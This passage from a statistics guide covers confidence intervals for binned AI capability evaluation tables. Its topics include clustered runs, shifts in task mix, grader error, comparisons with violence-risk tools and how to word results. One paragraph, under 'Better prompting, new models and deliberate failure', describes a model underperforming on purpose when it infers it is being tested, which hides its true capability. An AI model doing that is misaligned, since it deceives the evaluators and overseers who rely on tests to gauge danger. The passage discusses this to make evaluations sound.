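- *Width* allows one bin for every 50 runs, which keeps every 95% Clopper-Pearson interval under 30 points.
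- *Separation* requires 80% power for each neighbouring pair, by the normal approximation, when the bin probabilities rise evenly from 10% to 90%.
- *Guarantee* requires an error of at most 0.12 in all bins at once with α = 0.1, first by Gupta and Ramdas's formula and then by exact intervals.

A zero means even a single bin fails. The suggested number is a judgement based on the other columns, and the last column shows the widest 95% interval that could result.

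| Tasks | Width | Separation | Guarantee, formula | Guarantee, exact | Suggested bins | Widest interval in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 37 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 37 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 29 |
| 300 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 14 |

The size of the suite determines which test limits the number of bins. In a small suite, adding bins makes the intervals too wide long before it makes neighbouring bins hard to tell apart. At 1,000 tasks the width test would allow 20 bins, but their probabilities would be so close that most neighbours would be indistinguishable. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) shows a binned estimate whose errors with 1,000 test cases are due entirely to noise, so passing the width test is not enough to justify using 20 bins.

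Weather forecasters have reached similarly small numbers of bins. They use rank histograms to check whether observations fall evenly across the range of their forecasts, and well-calibrated forecasts should give a flat histogram. *On the number of bins in a rank histogram* (2020) recommends five or fewer bins for fewer than 100 data points. With 50 points or fewer and more than two bins, the chance that someone judging by eye will reject a good histogram is often at least half. The comparison is loose, because a rank histogram shows how many cases fall in each bin rather than how often an outcome occurs there, but readers will also judge a capability table by eye.

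Two bins for 60 tasks is the most debatable suggestion in the table. It fails the width test, so a strict evaluator would report a single success rate of 40% for the whole suite. That would hide a large and well-supported difference between low-scoring and high-scoring tasks, which seems worse than reporting two wide intervals. Sixty tasks can support at most three bins, and only if the evaluators expect the success rate to climb steeply with the score. Even then, they should expect to learn little from the middle row. If they expect almost no successes, or have no reason to think the score predicts the outcome, they should plan for one bin.

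## When the binomial assumption fails

A Clopper-Pearson interval keeps its stated coverage if the runs in the bin are independent draws from the population that the claim is about. Capability evaluations break this condition when evaluators run the same task repeatedly, write tasks in families, or apply the result to users whose tasks differ from those tested. Some of these departures can make a 95% interval badly wrong. Differences in difficulty between tasks do not invalidate the interval, although people often worry that they do.

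### Easy and hard tasks in one bin

Suppose half of the tasks whose runs land in a bin are easy, with a 95% chance of usable work, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. If the evaluators draw one of these tasks at random for each run, every run has a 50% chance of usable work, regardless of earlier results. The number of usable runs therefore follows the same binomial distribution as if every task had a 50% chance.

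This argument relies on the tasks being random draws. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, distinguish that situation from a fixed benchmark, where each task has its own success probability and nobody draws new tasks. With a fixed set of n tasks run once each, the count of usable runs varies less than the binomial formula assumes. If task i has success probability pᵢ and the average is p̄, the variance of the count is

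Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second is zero only if all tasks are equally hard. Any differences in difficulty reduce the variance, so the binomial interval for the average success rate on these particular tasks tends to be too wide.

With ten easy and ten hard tasks, as above, the variance of the count is 0.95, rather than the binomial value of 5. The 95% interval for 20 runs excludes the true average of 50% only if the count is 5 or lower, or 15 or higher. That happens in about 4% of studies that draw tasks at random, but in fewer than one in 10,000 studies that use these fixed tasks.

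The extra width is unnecessary only if the claim is limited to those 20 tasks. Most reports are meant to support claims about "tasks like these", so it matters that another set of 20 might have contained more easy ones. Experts usually write the tasks in a capability suite instead of drawing them from a list, so the population is at best the set of tasks the same experts might have written. A report should describe how they chose the tasks, because no calculation can show whether that population is the right one.

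### Twelve tasks run five times each

Suppose the 60 runs come from 12 tasks, each attempted five times. If a task is easy for the model, most of its five runs will succeed, so the later runs add less information than the first.

The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures how similar outcomes are across runs of the same task. It is 0 if one run's result doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all runs of a task always end the same way. For example, ρ is about 0.5 if half of the tasks succeed 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time.

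To see how much information is lost, let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. The number of usable runs among m runs of one task has a variance made up of m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv:

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the runs were independent, the variance would be mv. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the *effective sample size*. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 runs contain about as much information as 20 independent ones.

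An interval calculated without accounting for this is too narrow. In the example with success rates of 85% and 15%, the ordinary 95% interval for 60 runs would contain the true average of 50% in only about 79% of studies.

More runs of the same tasks don't help much. With 12 tasks and ρ = 0.5, doubling the runs per task to ten would raise the effective sample size only from 20 to about 22. Even unlimited runs could not raise it above 12/ρ, or 24. Running 60 different tasks once each would give 60 independent cases. Singh and Singh also find that tasks and runs are not substitutes. In their model, more tasks make the estimates more precise, while more runs per task extend what evaluators can estimate directly, such as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

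Different tasks can also form clusters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that benchmark authors often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4. Kaur also describes an expert who tries a hundred prompts in one session, adapting each to the last reply. She counts the session as one trial, because an independent repetition would require starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

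The unit being counted also affects what the percentage means. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval is 0.33–3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, even though a user typically sees one response to a prompt, not five.

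### Runs of one task in different bins

The model's five runs on one task may score 0.31, 0.48, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.74, which puts one run in the low bin, three in the middle and one in the high. The design effect for the middle bin depends on how many of each task's runs fall in that bin, and that number will usually differ between tasks.

The same derivation covers unequal numbers of runs per task if m is replaced by the sum of the squares of those numbers divided by the total number of runs. Suppose the middle bin has 20 runs from eight tasks, which contribute 5, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 runs. The squares sum to 70, so m is 70/20 = 3.5. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.25 and the effective sample size is about 9. Using the plain average of 2.5 runs per task would give about 11, which is too high because the tasks with many runs add most of the extra variance.

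The value of ρ may also differ between bins. Runs of the same task that get similar scores might be more alike than that task's runs overall, or the score might already account for most of what made them alike. Evaluators can't determine which is true by reasoning alone, and eight tasks provide very little data for estimating ρ in each bin.

Splitting a task's runs across bins also makes the rows of the table dependent. Fisher's exact test, used earlier to compare neighbouring bins, assumes independence, so it no longer applies. The Bonferroni correction still works if each bin's interval is valid.

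### The dispute over effective sample sizes

One remedy is to use the effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson formula. If experts approved 24 of the 60 runs, the ordinary interval is 27.6–53.5%. A design effect of 3 reduces this to 8 approved runs out of an effective 20, which widens the interval to 19.1–63.9%.

Kaur rejects using an effective sample size in the exact interval, because the interval assumes a count of outcomes from a whole number of independent trials. An effective sample size is generally not a whole number and doesn't count trials. She asks evaluators to report the Clopper-Pearson interval for the actual counts alongside an interval from a model that includes the dependence. One such model is the *beta-binomial*, in which each task has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Another option is generalized estimating equations, which estimate the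 average rate while allowing for correlation within tasks.

Survey statisticians have used the adjusted interval for decades. Their samples often include several people from the same neighbourhood, which creates the same problem as running one task several times. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed the adjustment for rare characteristics such as HIV infection. In simulations they describe as limited, it had better coverage than intervals based on the normal distribution, a logit transformation or a Poisson approximation. The US National Center for Health Statistics uses this version for its complex surveys, and CDC describes it as generally conservative.

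Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich report in *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs* (2004) that the simulated surveys had few clusters with many people in each, which is roughly the structure of a suite with few tasks and many runs. They compared the method with bootstrap intervals to see whether it also worked for a New Zealand gambling survey with 6,452 interviews, one person per household and very unequal weights.

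For lifetime problem gambling among Māori respondents, a simple bootstrap gave an interval of 0.9–3.2%, which excluded the survey estimate of 3.6%. A bootstrap that resampled within groups of similar respondents gave 1.7–5.6%, close to the adjusted exact interval of 1.8–6.4%. Gray and colleagues concluded that the adjusted interval is reliable for a wider range of surveys, but they didn't claim that either method is better. They had only one person per household, so their results are weak evidence about repeated runs.

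Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, call the corresponding adjustment of the Wilson interval ad hoc and propose an alternative.

For a capability suite, the equivalent of the bootstrap is to resample whole tasks. The evaluators draw 12 tasks with replacement from the original 12, keep all five runs of each drawn task, and recompute every bin's frequency. They repeat this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results. This method needs no estimate of ρ and handles runs of one task that fall in different bins. But it treats the 12 tasks as the whole population. If all the usable runs in a bin come from a single task, about 35% of the resamples leave that task out, so the bin's lower limit is always zero.

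The methods differ most when the count is zero, which is often the most important result in a dangerous-capability report. Suppose the low bin has 20 runs, five from each of four tasks, and none is usable. Because the outcomes don't vary, the evaluators can't estimate ρ from the data and have to assume a value. The table uses ρ = 0.5 for methods that need one.

| Method | Upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval |
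|---|---|
| Resampling whole tasks | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, treating 20 runs as independent | 16.8% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson with an effective sample size of 6.7 | 42.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson with one run from each of four tasks | 60.2% |

Resampling is useless here because every resample also contains zero usable runs. The beta-binomial and the adjusted interval use the same ρ but differ by seven points, which supports Kaur's description of the effective sample size as a first-order heuristic. In this example, though, the adjusted interval is the more cautious of the two.

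Only the 60.2% limit is guaranteed to hold when ρ is unknown. Four runs from four different tasks are independent, and a clean result on all 20 runs can't be more likely than a clean result on those four. The limit is loose because it rests on only four tasks.

Evaluators can estimate ρ when some runs are usable, but 12 tasks are too few to estimate it precisely. For 24 usable runs out of 60, the adjusted interval is about 39 percentage points wide if ρ is 0.3 and about 50 if it is 0.7. The beta-binomial also requires an estimate of ρ, and it assumes a particular distribution of difficulty. Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated evaluations with five questions per cluster and between 2 and 60 clusters. When there were few clusters, even standard errors corrected for clustering didn't give the stated coverage. They favour a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial, although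 its priors again matched those used to generate the simulated data.

Kaur is right that using an effective sample size loses the exact guarantee, but so does every alternative that uses all the runs. The adjusted interval is still much better than one that treats 60 clustered runs as independent. The best solution is to avoid the problem by running more tasks once each. The New Zealand statisticians made the same choice when they interviewed one person per household, because another household added more information than another member of the same one.

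If the repeated runs already exist, the evaluators can choose one run per task at random, without looking at scores or verdicts, and compute exact intervals from those runs. With only 12 tasks, these intervals will be very wide, so the report could add an interval based on all the runs. It should label that interval as approximate and state the assumed or estimated ρ.

Another exact option is to count tasks instead of runs. Singh and Singh record whether all of a task's runs failed and apply a Clopper-Pearson interval to these yes-or-no outcomes, one per task. If 7 of 12 tasks had at least one usable run in five attempts, the interval for the share of such tasks is 27.7–84.8%. An attacker who can try five times may care more about this rate than about the rate per run. To use this method in a binned table, the evaluators would have to assign each task to one bin, for example by its average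 score.

### A different mix of tasks

Even independent runs support claims only about the population they were drawn from. If real users attempt a different mix of tasks, the bin probability may change, because a bin's average depends on which tasks are in it.

Gupta and colleagues show how to correct for a change in the mix if its size is known. Each run gets a weight w, the share of such cases in the new population divided by their share in the old one. The corrected frequency for a bin is

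Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Yᵢ is 1 if run i was usable and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover the runs in that bin.

Suppose the invented suite is half planning tasks and half troubleshooting tasks, but real users would bring 20% planning and 80% troubleshooting. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for planning and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for troubleshooting. If the middle bin contains 12 planning runs, of which 6 were usable, and 8 troubleshooting runs, of which 1 was usable, the corrected frequency is

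(0.4 × 6 + 1.6 × 1) / (0.4 × 12 + 1.6 × 8) = 4/17.6 = 23%

compared with the original 35%. The correction also costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on eight runs. By the usual formula for weighted data, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 20 runs are worth about 14. The weighted frequency is no longer a simple count, so the Clopper-Pearson formula doesn't apply to it. Gupta and colleagues prove a different margin of error, which grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights. In this example the ratio is 4, so that factor is 16.

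The method assumes that only the mix has changed, so a planning run with a given score must be as likely to be usable in the new population as in the old one. The suite must also contain every kind of task in the new population, because weighting cannot account for a kind of task that the evaluators never tested.

Evaluators rarely know the weights, because few people who want to misuse a model disclose what they will ask of it. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from ordinary users. On a measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the user queries. The benchmark prompts therefore differ from ordinary use, but they might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

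Gupta and colleagues say that no distribution-free guarantee is possible if the weights are unknown and could be anything. Kaur's reason is that all the harm might come from a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. A test with no harmful results would then put no upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

When the mix of tasks is in doubt, a report can give the counts for each kind of task within a bin, so readers can apply their own weights. With 12 runs of one kind and 8 of the other, the interval for each kind would be very wide, but readers would see that the 35% depends on the mix.

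### Better prompting, new models and deliberate failure

Reweighting doesn't help when the relation between score and outcome changes. Kaur stresses that a measured harm rate depends on the model, but also on what threat the testers have in mind and how they sample, elicit the behaviour and score it.

If a second team gives the same model better tools and more time, more runs will probably reach the high bin, which the new counts will show. But the probability that work with a given score, such as 0.75, is usable could also change. It could rise if the tools fix errors that the rubric doesn't check, or fall if they help the model satisfy rubric items without improving the rest of the work.

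A new model version creates the same uncertainty, even if the tasks and rubric stay the same. The old table is a rough guide to what to expect, but experts have to judge some of the new model's work before anyone can say that 0.75 still means the same thing. Even if they can make only 20 new judgements in the high bin, these give a valid interval for the new model, which the larger old sample does not.

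A model may also perform badly on purpose when it infers that it is being tested. Kaur treats this as a real possibility and cites earlier work on it. The table could then accurately report the model's behaviour during the test but badly understate what it can do. More runs wouldn't fix this, because the same decision to underperform could affect all of them. Kaur recommends measuring how often a test procedure detects the capability in a reference model known to have it. But if the tested model hides its ability and the reference model doesn't, this check will overstate the test's sensitivity.

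### Mistaken verdicts

The binomial interval treats each expert verdict as the truth. Suppose experts approve 90% of the work that really is usable and also, by mistake, 10% of the work that isn't. If the true bin probability is p, the expected approval rate is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Even a bin with no usable work would have a 10% approval rate, so the low bin's single approval in 20 runs could easily be a mistake.

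If the two error rates are known and the same for every run, the evaluators can reverse the formula by subtracting 0.1 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.8. They can do the same to both ends of the interval without losing coverage, raising any result below 0% to 0% and lowering any above 100% to 100%.

| Bin | Approved | Interval for the approval rate | Interval for truly usable work |
|---|---|---|---|
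| Low | 1 of 20 | 0.1–24.9% | 0–18.6% |
| Middle | 7 of 20 | 15.4–59.2% | 6.7–61.5% |
| High | 16 of 20 | 56.3–94.3% | 57.9–100% |

The correction is sensitive to the error rates. If the experts approved only 68% of usable work, as METR's maintainers did with already merged patches, and still approved 10% of unusable work, the middle bin's interval would become about 9–85%. Evaluators usually have to estimate these rates from a small set of work whose quality they already know, which adds uncertainty that the table leaves out.

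Grading errors can also be correlated across runs. If two experts each judge half of the 60 runs and one is stricter, the verdicts form two clusters of 30. A correlation of only 0.05 between verdicts from the same expert gives a design effect of 2.45. Having both experts judge every run would show how often they disagree, but it would not reveal errors that they both make.

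## What a bin's frequency says about a single case, and how to word it

Suppose none of those problems arises, so the 20 runs in the middle bin come from 20 different tasks drawn at random from one population, and every expert verdict is correct. Then 7 usable runs out of 20 give a sound estimate of the bin probability, but no information about how much the tasks in the bin differ.

### Three bins with the same 35%

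The table shows three bins that could each produce this result. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that reruns of a task always score in the same bin and succeed or fail independently of each other.

| Tasks in the bin | Average chance of usable work | Chance that two runs of one task disagree | Chance of at least one success in five attempts at one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every task has a 35% chance | 35% | 45.5% | 88% |
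| Split: one third have a 95% chance, two thirds have 5% | 35% | 9.5% | 48% |
| Settled: 35% always succeed, 65% never do | 35% | 0% | 35% |

With one run per task, the number of usable runs follows the same binomial distribution in all three bins, as it did for the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks. For example, each bin has an 18.4% chance of exactly 7 usable runs out of 20. Running 20,000 tasks once each wouldn't help tell the bins apart, but running each task twice would. Among 20 tasks, about nine would have one usable and one unusable run in the uniform bin, compared with about two in the split bin and none in the settled bin.

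The Clopper-Pearson interval concerns only the average. In the split bin, the interval of 15.4–59.2% is correct because it contains the true average of 35%, but not one task has a probability inside it. If experts approved 7,000 of 20,000 single runs, the interval would shrink to 34.3–35.7%, and the tasks would still be at 5% and 95%. (The earlier theorem rules out useful distribution-free intervals even for single scores, which describe a case less fully than the task itself does.)

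A bin's average limits how many of its tasks can have a high chance of success. If the bin probability is 35%, at most 39% of the tasks can have a 90% chance or better, because a larger share would push the average above 35% even if the model never succeeded on the others. When none of a bin's 20 runs is usable, the upper limit on the bin probability is 16.8%, so by the same reasoning the model could still succeed every time on about one in six of the bin's tasks.

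The differences between tasks matter most when someone can try again. A user who gets five attempts at a middle-bin task, and can recognise usable work, succeeds 88% of the time in the uniform bin but 35% in the settled bin. Readers can't tell from a report with one run per task which figure is closer to the truth.

### The dispute over violence risk

Forensic psychologists and statisticians have long argued about the same question for offenders rather than tasks. Some courts hear evidence from actuarial risk assessment instruments, which turn facts about an offender into a score. The developers group the scores into categories and count how many earlier offenders in each category later committed further violence. For example, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide has nine categories based on 618 offenders. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people reoffended, or 35%.

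In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke claimed that such figures are nearly useless for a decision about one person. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, set out the calculation and reject it. Hart and his co-authors began with an ordinary Wilson interval for each category, which for 41 out of 116 is 27–44%. They then put n = 1 into the same formula, kept the proportion at 0.35, and treated the result as an interval for one person's risk:

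(0.35 + 1.92)/(1 + 3.84) ± 1.96/(1 + 3.84) × √(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.96) = 0.47 ± 0.44

This gives a range of 3% to 91%. They concluded that margins this wide made the test results "virtually meaningless" for individuals. The same substitution would give 0.1–81% for the low bin in the invented table and 13–99% for the high bin, so almost any binned report would fail by this standard.

Statisticians objected to setting n to 1 in the formula, where n is the number of people whose outcomes produced the proportion. Doing so discards the other 115 people and treats one person as having reoffended 0.35 times. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, wrote that with 1 in place of n "the formulae just don't mean anything". The Wilson interval is also a large-sample approximation. Imrey and Dawid note that if the true risk is 20%, a supposed 95% interval from a single real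 observation contains that risk only 80% of the time.

Their deeper objection is that the formula estimates the category's rate whether n is 116 or 1. Learning how people within a category differ would require repeated outcomes from the same people. Imrey and Dawid compare a group in which everyone has a 60% risk with another in which 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. As with the uniform and settled bins, one outcome per person isn't enough to distinguish the two groups.

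Hart and his co-authors illustrated their method with a card game in which a player wins unless the card is a diamond. For a single deal, they put a 95% interval of 12–99% around the 75% chance of winning. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, replied that anyone who knows what a standard deck contains knows that the probability is 75%. The player is uncertain about the outcome of the next deal but not about the probability of winning it.

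Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, conceded some of the criticisms. They blamed their ad hoc method on the developers, who hadn't built the instruments with logistic regression or survival analysis. They also argued that their conclusion still held. If the margins of error for individuals were not large, they said, then they were unknown or incalculable, which was unacceptable in tools used for life-and-death decisions.

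Later versions of the argument used regression. Cooke and Michie adapted a formula for predicting a continuous measurement and converted the result into a probability. Imrey and Dawid object that the formula relies on a constant spread of measurements around a line, which doesn't exist for yes-or-no outcomes. In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, Hart and Cooke (2013) fitted a logistic regression to data on 90 sex offenders, 16 of whom had a further investigation, charge or conviction for a sexual offence. According to Imrey and Dawid, the resulting intervals were genuine confidence intervals, but for the average risk of people with the same score. They were wide because the sample was small, and more data would narrow them.

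The critics were right about the calculation, but both sides accept that these data can't yield a statistical interval for a person's own risk. Hart and colleagues think this disqualifies the instruments until developers supply one. Imrey and Dawid reply that no other method can supply one either, and that a tool can prevent violence if it separates high-rate groups from low-rate ones. In their view, whether courts should confine people on such grounds is a question of social policy.

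Mossman and Sellke explain how a group interval can guide a decision. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard for any score range in which more than half of the work is usable. The high bin's interval, 56.3–94.3%, is entirely above 50%, so the developer can be fairly sure it would make the same choice if it knew the true rate. The middle bin's interval contains 50%, so the choice could be wrong, but going by the estimate of 35% is still sensible. They add that unspecified differences within a category shouldn't affect a rational decision-maker. This is convincing for a single decision by someone who knows only the category, but less convincing for a dangerous capability, because a person misusing a model can retry or pick the tasks on which it does best.

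### Which group a case belongs to

A group rate can still be the right number to act on in a single case. Mossman illustrates this with nine jars of pennies, in which the results of 618 draws match the violence data. Two sisters bet on whether the next penny from a given jar will come from the Denver mint. Neither can predict the penny, but a sensible price for a ticket that pays $1 if it is from Denver is the buyer's best estimate of the share of Denver pennies in the jar. Similarly, someone who knows only that a new, unjudged run scored between 0.35 and 0.70 could reasonably pay about 35 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the run is usable.

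The estimate for a single run depends on what else is known about it. In the earlier example with two kinds of task, experts approved 6 of 12 planning runs in the middle bin and 1 of 8 troubleshooting runs. For a new planning run in that bin, the estimate could be 35% from the whole bin or 50% from the planning runs alone. The planning runs resemble the new run more closely, but their interval is wide, at 21–79%.

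Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, illustrates it with Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, or the rate at which other students fail this one. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. Adding detail doesn't necessarily lead to one true value, because the group of people who match on every detail eventually shrinks to Karl himself.

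Imrey and Dawid distinguish an *individualized* risk, which is a group's rate applied to one of its members, from an *individual* risk, which belongs to that member alone. They blame much of the confusion between the two on short phrases such as "her risk", which make a number that came from other people sound like a property of the person. "This run's probability" is misleading in the same way, because the number is the frequency for the run's whole bin.

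### How other fields word group rates, and how readers take them

The standard wording of two risk tools shows the difference between stating a person's risk and reporting a group's past rate. Dawid quotes typical output from a program called Classification of Violence Risk, which puts the likelihood that a named person will commit a violent act in the next several months at 20 to 32 percent. The *Static-99R Coding Form*, for a tool that scores the risk of sexual reoffending, instead reports for the lowest score that offenders with the same score in the routine samples reoffended at a rate of 0.7% to 2.0% after five years.

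The sentence on the form is better because it states the group, the source of the data and the period. But it omits the number of offenders, so a reader can't tell whether the rate comes from fifty people or five thousand.

Such rates also go out of date. Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* refer evaluators to a separate handbook for interpreting and reporting scores, because the developers expected to update that material more often than the scoring rules. Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021) revised the five-year Static-99R rates and the report-writing templates in their *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, and told users that the new edition replaced all earlier ones. A capability table therefore needs a model version and a date.

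Wording can affect how readers judge a risk even when the result is the same. Evaluators can report a Static-99R result as a category, as a comparison with other offenders, or as a rate such as "30% reoffended in 5 years". Palo Alto University's *Juror ratings of risk appear dependent upon communication format in Static-99R reports* describes a study by Varela and colleagues in which jurors' ratings seemed to depend on the format. A developer should therefore choose one format before seeing the results and keep it for every model.

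A percentage is also ambiguous if the reader doesn't know what it is a percentage of. A listener could take "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" to mean rain over 30% of the region or for 30% of the day, when the forecaster means that it rains after about 30% of such forecasts. Similarly, "a 35% chance of usable work" could mean that 35% of runs are usable, that 35% of each document is correct, that 35% of experts would approve the work, or that 35% of users would succeed with it. Naming what was counted removes the ambiguity.

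### Sentences that carry their own context

A good sentence gives the count, the denominator, the kind of tasks, the model version and how the evaluators elicited the work. The following examples use the invented data and an invented model. This one could accompany a single table row:

> Experts found the work usable in 7 of 20 runs that scored from 0.35 to below 0.70 (35%; 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 15–60%). In each run, Model M version 2.1 made one attempt at a different biology planning or troubleshooting task from the expert panel, with web search and the evaluators' standard prompt.

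A caption can hold the details that all rows share, but people copy single rows into slides and news articles. Anyone who copies a row should include those details.

A summary needs to cover all the bins, so it should use the wider intervals that hold for all three at once:

> Model M version 2.1 made one attempt at each of 60 biology planning and troubleshooting tasks from the expert panel, with web search and the evaluators' standard prompt. Experts who did not see the scores found the work usable in 16 of 20 runs that scored 0.70 or more (51–96%), 7 of 20 that scored from 0.35 to below 0.70 (12–64%), and 1 of 20 that scored below 0.35 (0.04–30%). The intervals in parentheses have 95% simultaneous coverage. These rates describe groups of runs, and the rate for a particular task could be much higher or lower.

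If the experts had approved nothing in the low bin, its sentence should put the upper limit next to the zero:

> Of the 20 runs that scored below 0.35, experts found none usable (95% Clopper-Pearson interval 0–17%). In these runs, Model M version 2.1 attempted 20 biology planning and troubleshooting tasks from the expert panel once each, with web search and the evaluators' standard prompt. This result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about one in six.

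None of these sentences makes a claim about other tasks, later versions or better prompting, which would need the further evidence described earlier.

### Wording to avoid

| Faulty wording | What it wrongly implies | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "This run has a 35% chance of being usable." | The rate belongs to this run, whatever its task. | "Experts found 7 of the 20 runs in this score range usable." |
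| "The scores are calibrated to within 5%." | Every stated probability is within five points of the truth, perhaps even for single cases. | Give the count and interval for each bin. |
| "The model is 80% dangerous." | Danger is a quantity, and the model has 80% of it. | "Experts found 16 of the 20 runs that scored 0.70 or more usable." |
| "Low-scoring work is safe." | The rate is zero or negligible. | "Experts found 1 of 20 low-scoring runs usable, and the interval extends to 25%." |

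The first sentence has another fault if experts have already judged the run. They found its work either usable or not, so the report should give their verdict.

"Calibrated to within 5%" could mean the largest error in any bin or the *expected calibration error*, which Gupta and Ramdas define as the average gap between stated and true rates over all cases. Suppose three equally common bins have gaps of 0, 0 and 15 percentage points. The average gap is 5 points, but the stated rate for one bin, possibly the high one, is off by 15 points.

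Even perfect calibration wouldn't make the 5% claim true of single cases. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance. Her forecasts are calibrated, but it rains on every odd-numbered day. Twenty runs per bin also couldn't support the claim, because changing one verdict moves the observed frequency by five points. Each bin would need about 400 runs to guarantee a 95% interval that extends no more than five points either side of its midpoint.

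The sentence about danger omits that the 80% applies only to the third of runs that scored 0.70 or more. Across the whole suite, experts approved 40% of runs. The sentence also equates usable work with harm, although a person would still have to obtain the work, carry it out and succeed.

People also often misstate the interval, for example by writing that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 15% and 60%. For a Clopper-Pearson interval, the 95% describes the method, not this one result. One of the sisters in Mossman's story can properly say she is 95% sure of her interval, because it is Bayesian. A report that uses such language should also compute a Bayesian interval and state the prior.

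### Labels and rounding

Readers may take "low", "middle" and "high" as levels of risk rather than score ranges. The Static-99R form encourages this reading by labelling scores from −3 to 1 as low risk and scores of 6 or more as high risk. In the invented table, "low" would misdescribe the risk, since up to a quarter of low-scoring work could be usable. Row headings such as "score below 0.35" avoid the problem. In running text, "low-scoring" is safer than "low".

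Words for probabilities need fixed definitions. Dawid cites the scale from a 2013 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Mossman reports that US courts, without such a scale, differ on what number "likely" requires in laws about confining sexual offenders. On the climate panel's scale, the high bin's observed frequency of 80% would count as "likely", but its interval starts at 56.3%, so the data don't establish that the true rate is at least 66%. If a report uses such a word at all, it should print the count and interval beside it.

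Whole percentages are precise enough for 20 runs, and "35.0%" suggests a much larger sample. A report should round intervals outward, because rounding an end inward removes values the method included and can reduce coverage. The middle bin's 15.4–59.2% becomes 15–60%, and the high bin's 56.3–94.3% becomes 56–95%. The low bin's lower limit should stay at 0.1% rather than round to 0%, because one run was usable, so the rate can't be zero.

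Evaluators should never rescale the count. If they report 7 out of 20 as "about one in three" or "35 out of 100", a reader who takes those numbers as the real count would compute an interval of 1–91% or 26–45%, respectively, even though both seem to be fair paraphrases.

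## What grouping loses and what the alternatives offer

In the three-row table, a run that scored 0.36 and a run that scored 0.69 both count towards the same 35%, although experts would probably approve work like the second far more often. Grouping loses that difference, but the resulting interval doesn't depend on how outcomes vary with score. Evaluators can measure the loss with the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters use to grade stated probabilities.

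### Resolution with one, two and three bins

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the work was usable and 0 if not. Perfect predictions score 0, and stating 50% every time scores 0.25, so lower is better. If all runs in a bin get the same stated probability, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

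reliability = Σ nₖ(hₖ − fₖ)² / N

resolution = Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² / N

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Bin k contains nₖ of the N runs and has a stated probability hₖ and an observed frequency fₖ. The observed frequency over the whole suite is f.

Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the invented suite however the evaluators group the runs. Reliability is a penalty for stating probabilities that differ from the observed frequencies, so a low value is good despite the name. Stating 10%, 40% and 70% for the three bins would give a penalty of 0.005, and stating the observed frequencies would give zero.

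Resolution measures how far the bins' frequencies lie from the overall frequency. For the three bins it is (0.35² + 0.05² + 0.40²)/3 = 0.095.

| Bins | Resolution | Brier score on the same runs | Brier score, leaving out each run in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.169 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.145 | 0.161 |

Going from three bins to two gives up a quarter of the resolution, and going to one gives up the rest.

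The middle columns make fine groupings look better than they are. Sixty bins with one run each would have a resolution of 0.24 and a perfect Brier score, but would be useless for predicting the next run. The last column is a fairer comparison because it uses predictions for each run based only on the other runs in its bin. Three bins still do best there, by a slightly smaller margin.

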